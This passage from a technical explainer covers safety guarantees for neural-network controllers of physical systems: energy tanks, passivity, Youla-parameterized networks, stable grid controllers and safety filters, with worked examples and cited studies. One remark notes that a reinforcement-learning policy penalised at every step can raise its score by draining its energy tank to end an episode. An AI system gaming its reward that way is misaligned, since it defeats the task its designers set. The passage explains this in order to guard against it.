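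S(x(t₁)) ≤ S(x(t₀)) + ∫ s(u, y) dt

with the integral running from t₀ to t₁. A passive system is one whose supply rate is simply u times y, which for the mass is force times velocity. Van der Schaft (2017), in *L2-Gain and Passivity Techniques in Nonlinear Control*, requires the inequality to hold for every starting state and every allowed input. The plant's passivity therefore doesn't depend on the controller, but it limits only what the plant gives out. The controller can still put in as much energy as its motor allows.

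A steady push of 100 newtons, which holds the mass at 1 centimetre, stores 0.5 joules in the spring. The controller that reverses the push each time the mass turns around swings it out to 12.7 centimetres and stores about 81 joules. If the controller could supply only 12 joules in total, the mass could never move more than 4.9 centimetres, so a part that breaks at 5 centimetres would survive every sequence of pushes.

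### Joining two passive systems

Suppose the mass is attached to a second passive object, such as a rubber block. The two move at the same velocity and push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so any power that one receives comes from the other:

dS₁/dt ≤ Fv

dS₂/dt ≤ −Fv

Adding these gives

d(S₁ + S₂)/dt ≤ 0

The total stored energy can never exceed its starting value. If that energy is lowest at rest and increases in every direction away from rest, a system that starts close to rest stays close to it, which is what stability means here. This result is called the passivity theorem, and it also applies when the second system is a controller that measures velocity and returns a force. The proof assumes only that both systems are passive, so both can be nonlinear and arbitrarily complicated.

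The condition about rest matters because passivity and stability are different properties, as Hogan stresses in *Interaction Stability*, an MIT lecture. A puck on ice is passive, but after one push it can slide any distance. The balanced pole is also passive, because a falling pole only releases gravitational energy already stored in it. It still falls because its stored energy is not lowest when it is upright.

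### Touching something unknown

Hogan also gives an example of a robot that works well until it touches something. Its controller adds up past position errors and pushes in proportion to the total, a common way to remove small lasting errors. If G is the strength of this correction, the robot is stable by itself when

ck > Gm

but when it holds an object of mass M, it needs

ck > G(m + M)

With m = 1, c = 10, k = 100 and G = 500, in standard units, the robot is stable in free air and unstable when it holds anything heavier than 1 kilogram. A lump of metal cannot produce energy, so the energy in the growing swings comes from the controller. The controller's force depends on past errors, so it lags behind the motion and pushes at the wrong moments.

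Colgate and Hogan (1988), in *Robust control of dynamically interacting systems*, showed that a linear robot stays stable in contact with every passive object if and only if the robot and its controller are together passive at the point of contact. A designer who doesn't know what the robot will touch therefore cannot rely on any condition weaker than passivity.

The result assumes that the surroundings are passive. Tables and doors are, but people can add energy with their muscles. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (Zanella, Palli and colleagues, 2023) notes that friction and damping provide some margin, because the robot stays stable as long as it dissipates at least as much energy as the surroundings add.

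### Which controllers the theorem covers

A passive plant is stable with every passive controller, but these are a small subset of all controllers, and neural networks are not passive by default. For example, a network that turns sensor readings into forces could learn the rule F = 3v, which pushes the plant in the direction it is already moving. This would supply power at the rate 3v², and the swings would grow if that exceeded the power the damper removed. Training for speed or large movements might well produce such a rule.

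Some designers build networks that are passive for any setting of their weights. Others leave the network alone and limit the energy it can use, with a piece of software called an energy tank. It works as follows:

1. The designer fills the tank with a starting amount of energy, which is just a number in memory.
2. At each step the software multiplies the motor's force by the distance moved and subtracts the result from the tank.
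3. If the plant pushes the motor backwards, the result is negative. Some designs add that energy back to the tank, and some also credit energy that damping has turned into heat, up to a maximum level. In others the level can only fall.
4. When the level reaches a small reserve, the software blocks the controller's command or scales it down to what the tank can cover.

The plant gains energy at a rate of at most Fv while the tank loses it at rate Fv, so their combined energy can rise only if something outside pushes on the plant. Together, the plant and tank are therefore passive, whatever the controller commands. In the terms used for the oven, the guarantee covers any controller behind a safety filter, and its trusted base includes the position sensor, the motor's force control and the tank software.

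### A policy that empties the tank

Consider a 2-kilogram carriage on a frictionless rail. Its motor can push with up to 20 newtons and its tank starts with 9 joules, with no refilling. An adversarial policy pushes as hard as it can in one direction:

| Time | Force from then on | Distance moved | Speed | Energy left in tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 N | 0 m | 0 m/s | 9 J |
| 0.1 s | 20 N | 0.05 m | 1 m/s | 8 J |
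| 0.2 s | 20 N | 0.20 m | 2 m/s | 5 J |
| 0.3 s | 0 N | 0.45 m | 3 m/s | 0 J |
| 0.4 s | 0 N | 0.75 m | 3 m/s | 0 J |

No policy can drive the carriage faster than 3 metres per second from a standstill, because at that speed the carriage has all 9 joules from the tank. But the carriage is still moving when the tank runs out. If the rule then blocks every command, it also blocks braking, and the carriage coasts until it hits something. A better rule would still allow forces that oppose the motion, since these only take energy out of the carriage.

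Refilling the tank causes a different problem if the software overestimates friction. Suppose the rail has friction of 5 newtons for each metre per second, but the software uses a value of 6. When the motor holds the carriage at 2 metres per second, the software subtracts the 20 watts the motor uses from the tank but adds back 24 watts for friction. The tank's recorded energy rises by 4 joules every second, and the policy can later use that extra energy to move the carriage faster.

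### How much energy to put in the tank

Passivity holds for any finite amount of starting energy in the tank. Zanella and colleagues point out that a tank with too much energy therefore preserves passivity but leaves the controller free to do almost anything. They recommend basing the starting level on the task energy, the smallest amount with which the robot can finish its task. For a trained policy, an engineer can run the task many times without the tank, record the highest energy consumption and start the tank slightly above it. If the tank later runs out, that also suggests something unusual has happened.

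They tested this on a simulated seven-joint arm, using a door-opening policy that someone else had trained and that needed no retraining. They set the energy budget to the most the policy had used in any of 100 normal runs. When they disturbed the arm with an outside force, the policy's energy use kept growing without the tank, but stopped at the budget when the tank was in place.

In a second simulation, Zanella and colleagues trained two policies to swing up a pendulum, one with an energy tank and one without. Both ended with almost the same score and the same position error. The policy with the tank used less energy to complete the task, but it learned more slowly because each attempt ended when the tank ran out. During training, the other policy sometimes used almost 50 times as much energy. They also warn against negative rewards when training with a tank. If a policy loses points at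 every step, it can improve its score by emptying the tank to end the attempt.

Piccinelli, Meli and colleagues (2026) at the University of Verona combined an energy tank with a fallback controller in *Passive Reinforcement Learning with Optimal Control for Safe Convergence in Cyber–physical Systems*. A learned policy swings a pole upright by moving a cart along a 40-centimetre rail. When the pole is nearly upright, a linear controller takes over, calculated with a standard formula from a simplified model of the cart and pole. In simulation, the learned policies stayed on the rail whether or not they were trained with the energy limit, while a conventional swing-up method moved the cart almost a metre from the centre. On real hardware, the policy trained with the limit steadied the pole in under 3 seconds, compared with 5 for the conventional method.

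The team then pushed the real pole repeatedly. The controllers recovered until a large push at 30 seconds led the policy to use up the energy in the tank. The software then cut the motor's force to zero, and the pole swung freely. Losing motor force is harmless for an 80-gram pole on a bench, but not for a humanoid robot.

The tank started with 312 joules, based on what the conventional method used. Raising the pole from hanging to upright takes only about 0.17 joules, and one push at the real motor's full 20 newtons along the entire rail would use 8 joules. The motor and the rail therefore limit each push long before the tank does. The tank instead limits how long the policy can keep shaking the cart back and forth. Piccinelli and colleagues also simulated a six-joint UR5 arm, for which their formula gives a starting level of 125,000 joules. The arm completed its task without emptying the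 tank, but this limit rules out very little, since that much energy could lift the real arm, which weighs about 18 kilograms, nearly 700 metres.

The tank also applies only to the learned policy. When the linear controller is active, stability depends on that controller working properly in the region around upright. The team estimated the size of that region by testing random points on its boundary, so they could have missed a point where the controller fails.

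### Robots that work by touch

Robots that push, slide or insert things often imitate a spring, and a learned policy may adjust the spring's stiffness. Stiffening a compressed spring adds energy. For example, raising the stiffness from 300 to 1,000 newtons per metre at 3 centimetres of compression adds about 0.3 joules. A policy that keeps the spring soft while it is being compressed and stiffens it before it rebounds can repeatedly release more energy than the spring took in.

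Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, tested such policies on an arm that finds its way through a maze by touch. They limited both the energy in the tank and the rate at which it could flow out. Training under these limits had a cost. The table shows how often the policies finished the simulated maze, each judged by the limits it was trained with:

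| Limits during training | Average success |
|---|---|
| No energy limit | 100% |
| 8 J | 99.3% |
| 4 J | 91.3% |
| 8 J and 0.7 W | 62% |

The last figure varied widely between training runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to exploration, because a policy that is not allowed to increase stiffness quickly has trouble learning to navigate the maze.

The policy trained without energy limits consistently took energy out too fast when judged against a budget of 6 joules and a flow limit of 0.5 watts. A filter that enforced both limits eliminated all the energy violations and raised success for every policy, although one policy still exceeded the separate 40-newton force limit twice. On a real arm, the policies trained with energy limits each succeeded in all three attempts. The one trained without them failed one of its three attempts because it pressed too hard at a turn.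 Three attempts are too few to compare success rates.

Zhang and colleagues left the filter off during training because it would have corrected bad commands before the policy could learn from their effects. This is reasonable in simulation, but a policy that trains on a real robot needs the filter's protection from the start.

How much a tank slows a robot down also depends on how the policy moves. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) compared two policies under the same limits on energy and power. One planned whole smooth movements, and the other chose a new velocity at every step. In a real maze about a metre long, the smooth policy succeeded 89% of the time and the step-by-step policy 60%. The tank intervened so often with the jerkier step-by-step policy that the robot's movements became hesitant. Measured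 power still exceeded the limit 2.3% of the time with the smooth policy and 3.1% with the step-by-step policy, so scaling the commands did not fully control what happened at contact.

Huang and colleagues' tank subtracts energy for braking as well as for speeding up, so if the carriage with 9 joules used more than 4.5 to accelerate, it would not have enough left to stop. They acknowledge that a fixed budget can be too restrictive and suggest adjusting it during the task, but whatever adjusts the budget then becomes part of the trusted base.

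### A large model that only makes proposals

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) uses an energy tank to limit one with 7 billion parameters. The model chooses which object to handle and proposes how heavy, damped and stiff the arm should feel. A separate program runs 250 times a second and clips these values to fixed ranges. It also requires enough damping to offset any increase in the mass the arm imitates, and it applies further changes only as far as the energy in the tank allows.

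Cao and colleagues fed this program 1,000 adversarial proposals, and none of the resulting settings broke the passivity condition. Without the damping rule, 50.5% broke it. These were tests of the program's calculations, not of robot movements.

Other simulations showed that meeting the passivity condition does not always keep force and torque within their limits. In 192 attempts to insert a connector, the system never broke the condition, but about nine attempts exceeded the force limit, the torque limit or both. In a separate set of 144 simulated trials, the robot stayed within all its limits every time when the model had live images and instructions, but only 79% of the time when random proposals went through the same program. The program guaranteed passivity for any source of proposals, but how hard the robot pressed still depended on the source.

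On a real arm, the full system inserted the connector in 27 of 30 attempts. A plain energy-tank controller succeeded in 18, and a version with the protective program but without the model's guidance succeeded in 11, so the model's knowledge of the task probably accounts for much of the improvement. Because passivity does not limit peak force, Cao and colleagues rely on a separate monitor that slows the arm at a sideways force of 15 newtons and stops it at 25. No attempt reached 15 newtons.

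### Passive but dangerous

In the spring model behind the robot injury limits, the peak force from a given amount of energy grows with the square root of the stiffness of what the robot hits. In that model, 0.32 joules is enough to reach the 160 newtons allowed on a trapped forearm, and the same energy produces 800 newtons against a hard fixture 25 times as stiff. A budget of 0.32 joules would also make the robot nearly useless for lifting, since raising a 1-kilogram load by a metre takes 9.8 joules. An energy tank large enough for the robot's task can therefore hold far more energy than is safe in a collision with a person.

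Limiting the flow of energy slows sudden releases. A 10-watt limit would make the carriage take about 0.9 seconds, instead of 0.3, to reach 3 metres per second. The extra time could let another safeguard act, but the final speed would be the same. A power limit also does little about steady pressure, because a robot that presses on something without moving uses no mechanical power.

An energy limit also does not keep a robot out of places where it should not be. A safety filter can do that by using a barrier function to keep the plant inside a boundary, but its corrections may add energy and break passivity. In *A Machine Learning approach to passivity-preserving safety-critical control* (2026), Maiani, Baldisseri and Pietrabissa trained a neural network to shrink the permitted region so that the filter can keep the plant inside it and preserve passivity. Inside the smaller region, each correction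 should add no more power than the plant already dissipates and should stay within the motors' limits. They simulated a cart heading for a wall and a two-joint arm avoiding an obstacle. Their method starts from a controller that is already passive, so it does not cover an arbitrary learned policy. Training also checks only a sample of states, so violations may still occur at other states.

Delay can break passivity even when the control law looks passive on paper. Suppose software imitates a spring of stiffness K and updates its force once every T seconds. Something presses into the spring to a depth X at speed v, then withdraws at the same speed. Between updates the force is slightly out of date, so it is too weak on the way in and too strong on the way out. Over the round trip, the imitation spring gives out KXvT more energy than it absorbed. With K = 1,000 newtons per metre, a depth of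 3 centimetres, a speed of 0.5 metres per second and updates every 10 milliseconds, the excess is 0.15 joules, a third of what a real spring would store at that depth. Friction of b newtons per metre per second removes 2bXv over the same trip, so it covers the excess only if

b ≥ KT/2

which is 5 in this example. Updating ten times as often reduces the friction needed to 0.5.

The same delay can cause errors in the tank's energy count. If the carriage's software had calculated each step's energy from the force and the speed at the start of that tenth of a second, it would have subtracted 0, 2 and 4 joules over the first three steps. It would then have shown 3 joules left when the policy had used all 9. Zanella and colleagues instead multiply the force by the measured distance, which gives the exact energy if the force stays constant during the step. But the software can measure that distance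 only after the carriage has moved, so the reserve must cover the most energy that one step can use. At 3 metres per second, with 20 newtons and 10-millisecond steps, that is 0.6 joules.

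## Neural controllers that are stable for every setting of their weights

An energy tank checks each command before it reaches the motor, without changing the neural network. Another approach restricts the network itself so that no weights chosen in training can make the plant unstable. The oven controller that multiplied its output by 0.68 was a simple case of restricting the network, but it only capped the size of the command. Stability is harder to build in because it depends on how the network's commands affect its later inputs through the plant and the sensors.

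### Feedback from the prediction error

Suppose a learned controller heats or cools a room once an hour. Let y be the number of degrees by which the room is above its target. If nobody intervenes, half of this difference disappears every hour, so

y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + u(t) + d(t)

where u is the controller's command and d is a disturbance, such as an open window. An ordinary controller responds to y. If training leads it to the rule u = −2y, the room follows y(t+1) = −1.5 y(t), and a difference of 1 degree becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.4, and keeps growing.

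Now add a model of the room to the controller. The model receives the same commands and predicts the difference ŷ, and the controller responds only to the prediction error e = y − ŷ. As a diagram in words: command → room and model → measurement minus prediction → Q → next command. Q is whatever rule turns prediction errors into commands. Subtracting the model's equation from the room's gives

e(t+1) = 0.5 e(t) + d(t)

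The command cancels out because it moved the room and the prediction by the same amount. The prediction error therefore depends only on the disturbances, so the controller's commands cannot feed back through it and grow. The loop is stable as long as Q is stable, that is, as long as Q turns bounded errors into bounded commands and errors that die away into commands that die away. With the rule u = −2e, a disturbance of 1 degree takes the room through 1, −1.5, −1.75, −1.4 and −0.9 degrees and then back towards zero.

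This is the simplest case of the Youla parameterization, which Dante Youla and Vladimír Kučera developed independently in the 1970s. For a stable linear plant, every linear controller that keeps the loop stable is equivalent to some stable Q. The bad rule u = −2y also has an equivalent Q, but that Q needs an internal memory that is multiplied by −1.5 every hour, so requiring Q to be stable excludes this rule.

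### Making Q a neural network

The remaining task is to keep Q stable whatever training does. Suppose Q has a single memory m, which follows m(t+1) = a m(t) + e(t). Q is stable only if a lies between −1 and 1, and training a directly could push it outside that range. If the program instead calculates a = 0.99 tanh(w) and trains w, Q is stable for every value of w. Without the factor of 0.99, the memory might never fade, because tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1 in the single-precision arithmetic common in machine learning.

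Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, found a similar conversion for large networks with memory. Every list of raw parameters gives a network that is contracting: if two copies start in different states x and z but receive the same inputs, then

|x(t) − z(t)| ≤ β αᵗ |x(0) − z(0)|

for some constant β and some α below 1. The class is broad enough to include all stable linear systems and all deep feedforward networks. Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Youla-REN*, used these networks as the Q in a nonlinear version of the Youla parameterization.

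A nonlinear plant may need a stabilising controller before the method applies. In *Neural System Level Synthesis*, Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2022) start from a known plant and a base controller that already stabilises it. They show that combining this controller with a freely chosen stable operator gives all the stabilising policies and no others. Their later work calls the approach performance boosting, because the plant is already stable and the network only has to improve its performance. *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) guarantees stability even if training stops early or the true dynamics are unknown, though an uncertain model restricts the choice of networks.

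These two results assume that sensors measure the plant's whole state. Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2024) removed that assumption in *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses*. Their plant must be stable, and a small change in its input may change its output by at most a proportionate amount. Any stable Q, combined with a copy of the plant inside the controller, then gives a stable loop, and every stabilising controller can be written this way. In the version they use for training, "stable" means that if the squares of all the disturbances add up to a finite total, so do the squares of all the outputs and commands.

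They tested the method on two simulated robots that had to pass through a narrow corridor to reach their targets. A base controller pulled each robot towards its target like a spring, and a recurrent equilibrium network added other forces. Under the base controller alone, the robots collided. After the network was trained on 100 random starting positions, the robots got through without collisions. Each training run lasted only 100 time steps, but the stability guarantee has no time limit, so the robots also settle at their targets afterwards.

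Ordinary training can easily miss instability that appears later. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Youla structure with networks that act directly on the measurements. On a classic control problem where the best controller is close to an unstable one, some of the direct networks seemed stable during training runs but diverged in longer tests. The Youla networks stayed stable throughout and came close to the best possible score. In another test, the reward penalised only control effort, so the highest-scoring policy was to do nothing, which would have left the plant unstable. The Youla network reduced its effort without losing stability.

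### When the model is wrong

The command dropped out of the room's prediction error because the model was exact. Suppose the real heater and cooler are 20% stronger than the model assumes. Then

e(t+1) = 0.5 e(t) + 0.2 u(t) + d(t)

and the command is back in the loop. The rule u = −2e still works, since it gives e(t+1) = 0.1 e(t) when there is no disturbance. But u = −10e gives −1.5 e(t), which diverges as fast as the original bad rule.

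A steady command of 1 degree an hour eventually shifts the prediction error by 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4 degrees, and no other pattern of commands has a larger effect for its size. Any signal therefore shrinks on each trip around the loop if Q always amplifies errors by less than 1/0.4 = 2.5. The rule u = −5e exceeds this limit and happens to be stable, but the limit also has to cover rules that push the wrong way, such as u = 2.5e, under which an error never fades. If the heater is only 10% stronger than the model assumes, the limit doubles to 5.

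Galimberti and colleagues prove the same condition for nonlinear plants. The gain of Q must stay below 1/γ, where γ is the gain of the difference between the real plant and the model. They acknowledge that engineers will probably not know γ, and suggest lowering Q's gain until the loop becomes stable. That may be a sensible way to tune a controller, but it doesn't guarantee stability before the first test.

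Responding to the prediction error is still much better than responding to the temperature directly. A command can shift the room's temperature by up to 1.2/0.5 = 2.4 times the command's size, so the same calculation would limit a network that responds to the temperature y to a gain of about 0.42, a sixth of what the Youla structure allows.

Barbara and colleagues used a refined version of this calculation, with different limits for fast and slow signals, to balance a pole on a simulated cart. The pole's mass ranged from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms, and they designed the base controller for 0.2. Their network kept the pole balanced across the whole range, in tests eight times as long as the training runs. It performed almost as well as a standard optimal controller designed for the true mass. A conventional network with memory, added to the same base controller, became unstable with the lightest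 poles.

However, the simulated cart and pole were linear, so a base controller that could recover from a small lean could recover from any lean. A real pole that leans too far for its motor to right it will fall whatever the network's weights are, and the network's extra force could push it that far. Both this test and the corridor test were simulations, so the experimenters chose the mismatch between plant and model. A real cart would add friction, delay and sensor errors that might fall outside the planned range.

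An exact model may also not be enough if the plant is nonlinear. Barbara and colleagues give an example that amounts to replacing 0.5y with 0.5|y| in the room's equation. The command no longer cancels completely, because its effect on the next prediction error depends on whether the room and the model are above or below zero. With a steep Q and a constant disturbance of 2, two runs from different starting points never converge. Both stay within a range whose size depends on the disturbance, so the loop is still bounded but no longer contracting.

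### Networks that steady a power grid

A power grid is hard to model exactly because lines and generators keep switching in and out. A different restriction on the network works here, and it doesn't require the controller to contain a model of the grid.

The generators on a grid turn in step with one another. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Solar farms and batteries connect through inverters, electronic devices that can adjust their power quickly by almost any rule. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, describe each connection point, or bus, by an equation of the form

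M ω′ = p − Dω − u(ω) − (power flowing to other buses)

Here ω is the local frequency's deviation from normal, M is inertia, D is damping and p is the net power supplied. The controller reduces the inverter's output by u, which depends only on ω. If u rises whenever ω rises, the controller takes energy out of any swing, like the damper in the passivity theorem. Cui and colleagues prove that if the controller at every bus has this property, the grid returns exponentially to a steady frequency.

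The shape of the curve is otherwise free, so training can make it steep in some places and flat in others. Cui and colleagues build it from straight segments. Training adjusts the slope of each segment, and the program prevents any slope from becoming negative.

They tested this on a standard simulated grid based on New England, with 10 generators and 39 buses. A combined measure of frequency deviations and control effort was on average about 11% lower than with the best linear controllers. A network they trained without the restriction caused large oscillations on the simulated grid, even though its training score had settled normally.

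The proof assumes that lines lose no power, that voltages stay constant and that the phase angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees. Cui and colleagues say the result holds from every starting state that meets the angle condition. That seems too broad, because two buses with very different frequencies could drift more than 90 degrees apart before the controllers slowed them down. But the proof does not depend on the generators' exact inertia or the layout of the lines, and the simulations used a more detailed generator model than the proof.

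Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021) applied a similar restriction to voltage in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*. They tested it on a 56-bus model of a local Southern California Edison network. Compared with a widely used linear rule, the learned controller cut the cost of handling disturbances by more than 30% and responded in a third less time. It always stabilised the voltage, while standard reinforcement learning often failed to. Feng, Shi and colleagues, in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, extended the stability guarantee to the learning period, which matters if the controller trains on a real grid.

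A rising curve can still be too steep for a controller that acts in steps. If each step corrects 2.5 times the current error, an error of 1 becomes −1.5 and then 2.25. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) therefore also caps the slope. It reports that a network trained without these restrictions was unstable.

Requiring each controller's output to rise with its own local error can be stricter than necessary. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) replaces this requirement with a looser condition on all the controllers together, which they can meet by sharing measurements. The guarantee then covers more controllers, but they have to communicate.

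### What "every setting" covers

"Every setting of the weights" refers to the numbers that training adjusts, which the program then converts into the weights the network uses. The conversion is essential because the weights and biases of a rising network need to satisfy constraints, as *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) notes. If the saved file contains the converted weights, someone who edits it could give a segment a negative slope. A safer program would store the raw numbers and convert them each time it starts, or check the converted weights before using them.

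The table compares the room's controller, which responds to prediction errors, with the rising grid controllers:

| Change | Room controller | Grid controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Any new raw parameters, even malicious ones | Stable if the model is exact | Stable |
| Training stops early or uses a bad reward | Stable if the model is exact | Stable |
| An ordinary network replaces this one | Not covered | Not covered |
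| Someone alters the built-in model or the conversion | Not covered | Not covered |
| The plant changes | Stable if Q's gain is low enough for the mismatch | Stable while the assumptions about the grid hold |

The first two rows are an advantage over testing. An operator can retrain the controller every night without proving stability again, and someone who can change only the raw parameters cannot destabilise the loop. Unlike with the 380°F oven, though, someone needs to know which program is running, because the program is part of the trusted base, along with the sensors and either the model of the room or the assumptions about the grid.

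The room's model must also receive the command the heater actually carries out. If Q commands 10 degrees of heating and the heater can supply only 3, a model that receives the 10 will be wrong by 7 degrees an hour later, and Q will then respond to an error it caused.

### Stable but unsafe

A stable loop can still do a lot of damage before it settles. With an exact model and the rule u = −100e, a 1-degree disturbance takes the room to 99.5 degrees below its target, then to 99.75 and 74.9 degrees below, and eventually back to the target. The rule meets the definition of stability, but the room would be uninhabitable for hours.

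The corridor test has the same gap. Training penalised collisions, but the stability theorem does not cover them, and the simulated robots were points that could pass through each other. A bad set of weights could send both robots through the same spot at the same time, and the theorem would still hold because both would reach their targets.

Limiting Q's gain gives an actual range of temperatures. Suppose that disturbances never exceed 1 degree an hour, that Q has no memory, and that it amplifies errors by at most g. In a room that starts on target with an exact model, the prediction error never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 degrees, so the command never exceeds 2g. The room therefore stays within

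(2g + 1)/(1 − 0.5) = 4g + 2

degrees of its target. For g = 2 that is 10 degrees, whatever the weights. A weak actuator gives a limit without any condition on the program. If the equipment can heat or cool the room by at most 3 degrees an hour, the room stays within (3 + 1)/0.5 = 8 degrees of its target under every controller, including the rule u = −2y that diverged at the start.

Other limits, such as how close a robot may come to a wall, depend on the plant's state, and designers can add those separately. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) adds a projection step to performance boosting. This step acts as a small safety filter inside the controller, moving the network's contribution to the command into a permitted set. The constraints then hold along with stability, provided the designer calculated the permitted set correctly.

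## Safety filters that override a learned controller

The cut-out on the 550°F oven was a simple safety filter. Safety filters suit plants powerful enough to do damage and controllers too large to check, including neural networks that have flown a fighter jet.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical filter into three parts. A monitor measures how close the plant is to danger. A backup controller, usually much simpler than the learned one, can take over and keep the plant safe. A switching rule determines which controller's command reaches the actuators. In the oven, these are the thermometer, the command that turns the heater off, and the 390°F threshold.

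### When to brake for the driver

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car towards a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second. The car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at up to 5 m/s². A filter checks the gap to the obstacle every 0.1 seconds, and its backup controller brakes as hard as it can.

The filter has to step in while braking will still work, and it must allow for the time until its next check. If it lets a command through, the worst that can happen is 0.1 seconds of full acceleration:

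- The car covers 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 1.0 metres.
- Its speed rises to 10.3 metres per second.
- Stopping from that speed takes 10.3²/(2 × 5) = 10.6 metres.

The filter must therefore override the controller whenever the gap is under about 11.6 metres. For speed v, time t between checks, acceleration a and braking b, the gap it needs is

vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b)

At 20 metres per second this comes to about 43 metres, nearly four times as much for twice the speed.

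A filter that reads the controller's command doesn't have to assume the worst possible command. If the controller commands coasting, the car covers 1 metre before the next check and needs 10 more to stop. At a gap of 11.3 metres, the filter could allow coasting but not acceleration.

If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, the car needs a gap of 1.0 + 10.3²/(2 × 4), or about 14.3 metres. A filter set for dry-road braking would still allow full acceleration at a gap of 11.7 metres. The filter would start braking 0.1 seconds later, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second.

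### Why any controller is safe behind a perfect filter

Let F(x, u) again be the state that follows when the plant is in state x and receives command u. Let C be a region inside the safe set, and let B(x) be the backup's command in state x. A filter is perfect if three things are true:

1. It knows x exactly, and its model F matches the plant.
2. The backup keeps the plant in C, so F(x, B(x)) is in C for every x in C.
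3. It passes a command u only if F(x, u) is in C, and otherwise sends B(x).

A plant that starts in C then stays there forever, whatever the controller commands. The proof is by induction. Suppose the plant is in C at some step. If the filter passes the command, the next state is in C because the filter has just checked that. If the filter sends the backup's command, the next state is in C because of the second condition. The same argument then applies to every later step. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) prove their own filter safe this way in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*.

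For the car, C contains every combination of gap d and speed v for which d is at least v²/(2b). Braking reduces d and v²/(2b) by the same amount, so a braking car never leaves C.

The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its commands, so it covers a network of any size, even one that an attacker has trained. But the guarantee now depends on the filter as well as the plant. The 380°F oven stays under 400°F without a monitor because its heater is weak, whereas the car's engine can drive it into the obstacle and only the filter prevents that. The trusted base now includes the sensors for gap and speed, the assumed strength of the brakes, the brakes themselves and a computer that finishes each check on time. The controller must also have no way to alter any of these.

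### Five ways to find the region

The proof assumes C and the backup are already known, but finding them is most of the work. The largest possible C is the viability kernel, the set of states from which the plant can still be kept safe.

**Simplex architecture.** The computer scientist Lui Sha described Simplex in 2001 as a way to use complex software without trusting it. Engineers design a simple backup controller and calculate in advance a region of states where it works, often an ellipse around the plant's resting point. The learned controller runs the plant while the state is well inside this region, and the backup takes over near the edge. This takes very little computation while the plant runs, but an ellipse can be much smaller than the viability kernel.

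Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues applied a switching filter of this type to a simulated pendulum that a motor balances upright in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*. The filter kept the pendulum's lean within 0.3 radians (about 17°) and its speed within 0.6 radians per second while a hostile controller applied full torque one way and then the other. However, the ellipse covers only about 17% of the permitted combinations of lean and speed, whereas the viability kernel covers about half. Near the ellipse's edge, the motor also switched rapidly between the two controllers' commands, which could wear out real equipment.

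**Shielding.** Computer scientists developed shields for systems with a finite number of states, and Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning in 2018. A program starts with the forbidden states and marks every state in which every available action might lead to a forbidden or marked state. It repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states form C, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of it. The result is exact for the finite model, but the number of states grows quickly as objects are added. A warehouse robot on a grid of 10,000 squares has 10,000 possible positions, and adding two forklifts raises the number of combinations to a trillion.

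**Control barrier functions.** These describe the region with a function h that is positive inside C and zero at its edge. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive constant α. The plant may approach the edge quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets closer. Of all the commands that meet the condition, the filter sends the one closest to the controller's, so it makes small corrections early on.

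One barrier function for the car is h = d/2 − v, with d in metres and v in metres per second. At the edge, where v = d/2, the car must slow at a rate of v/2. At 10 metres per second, that is 5 metres per second squared, the most the brakes can deliver on a dry road. The car would slow down gradually, but at that speed it could come no closer than 20 metres, compared with 11.6 metres for the filter that brakes at the last moment. This h also fails above 10 metres per second, because the car would need stronger brakes. Finding an h that respects the actuators' limits is the main difficulty for complicated plants.

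**Hamilton–Jacobi reachability** computes the viability kernel itself. Let V(x) be the worst violation of the limits that occurs if the best possible controller takes over in state x. The kernel is the set of states where V is zero or negative. For the car, V is v²/(2b) − d. The calculation can treat disturbances such as wind as an opponent who always makes the worst move. For most plants, a computer has to solve for V on a grid. With 100 points per variable, a pendulum with two variables needs 10,000 points, and a robot arm with six needs a trillion.

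At each step, a **predictive filter** searches for a sequence of commands that keeps the system within the limits and ends in a small region that engineers have already shown to be safe. It chooses the sequence whose first command is closest to the controller's, sends that command and then searches again. If a search fails, the filter can carry out the rest of the last plan it found. The designer doesn't have to describe all of C in advance, but the computer has to solve an optimisation problem within every time step. A plan that brings the car to rest from 10.3 metres per second, after one step of acceleration, takes 22 commands.

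### Networks inside the filter

All five methods need a model, and the more exact ones require a lot of computation as the number of variables grows. Researchers have therefore started to use neural networks in the filter as well, with guarantees that vary widely in strength.

Clement and colleagues trained small networks, with two layers of 32 units, to approximate V for a fixed backup controller. A program searched for whole regions where a network was wrong and retrained it on examples from those regions. An exhaustive solver then checked that the states the network labelled safe met the safety limits and that the backup never took the system out of those states. The final check took between 3 and 70 seconds on average. The learned controller can be far larger than these networks because the solver doesn't have to examine it.

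The method was tested on five simulated systems with two to six state variables. For a pendulum, the verified region contained 97% of the states from which the backup worked, but for a pole balanced on a cart it contained only 45%. The states left out are not necessarily dangerous, but the filter would intervene there needlessly.

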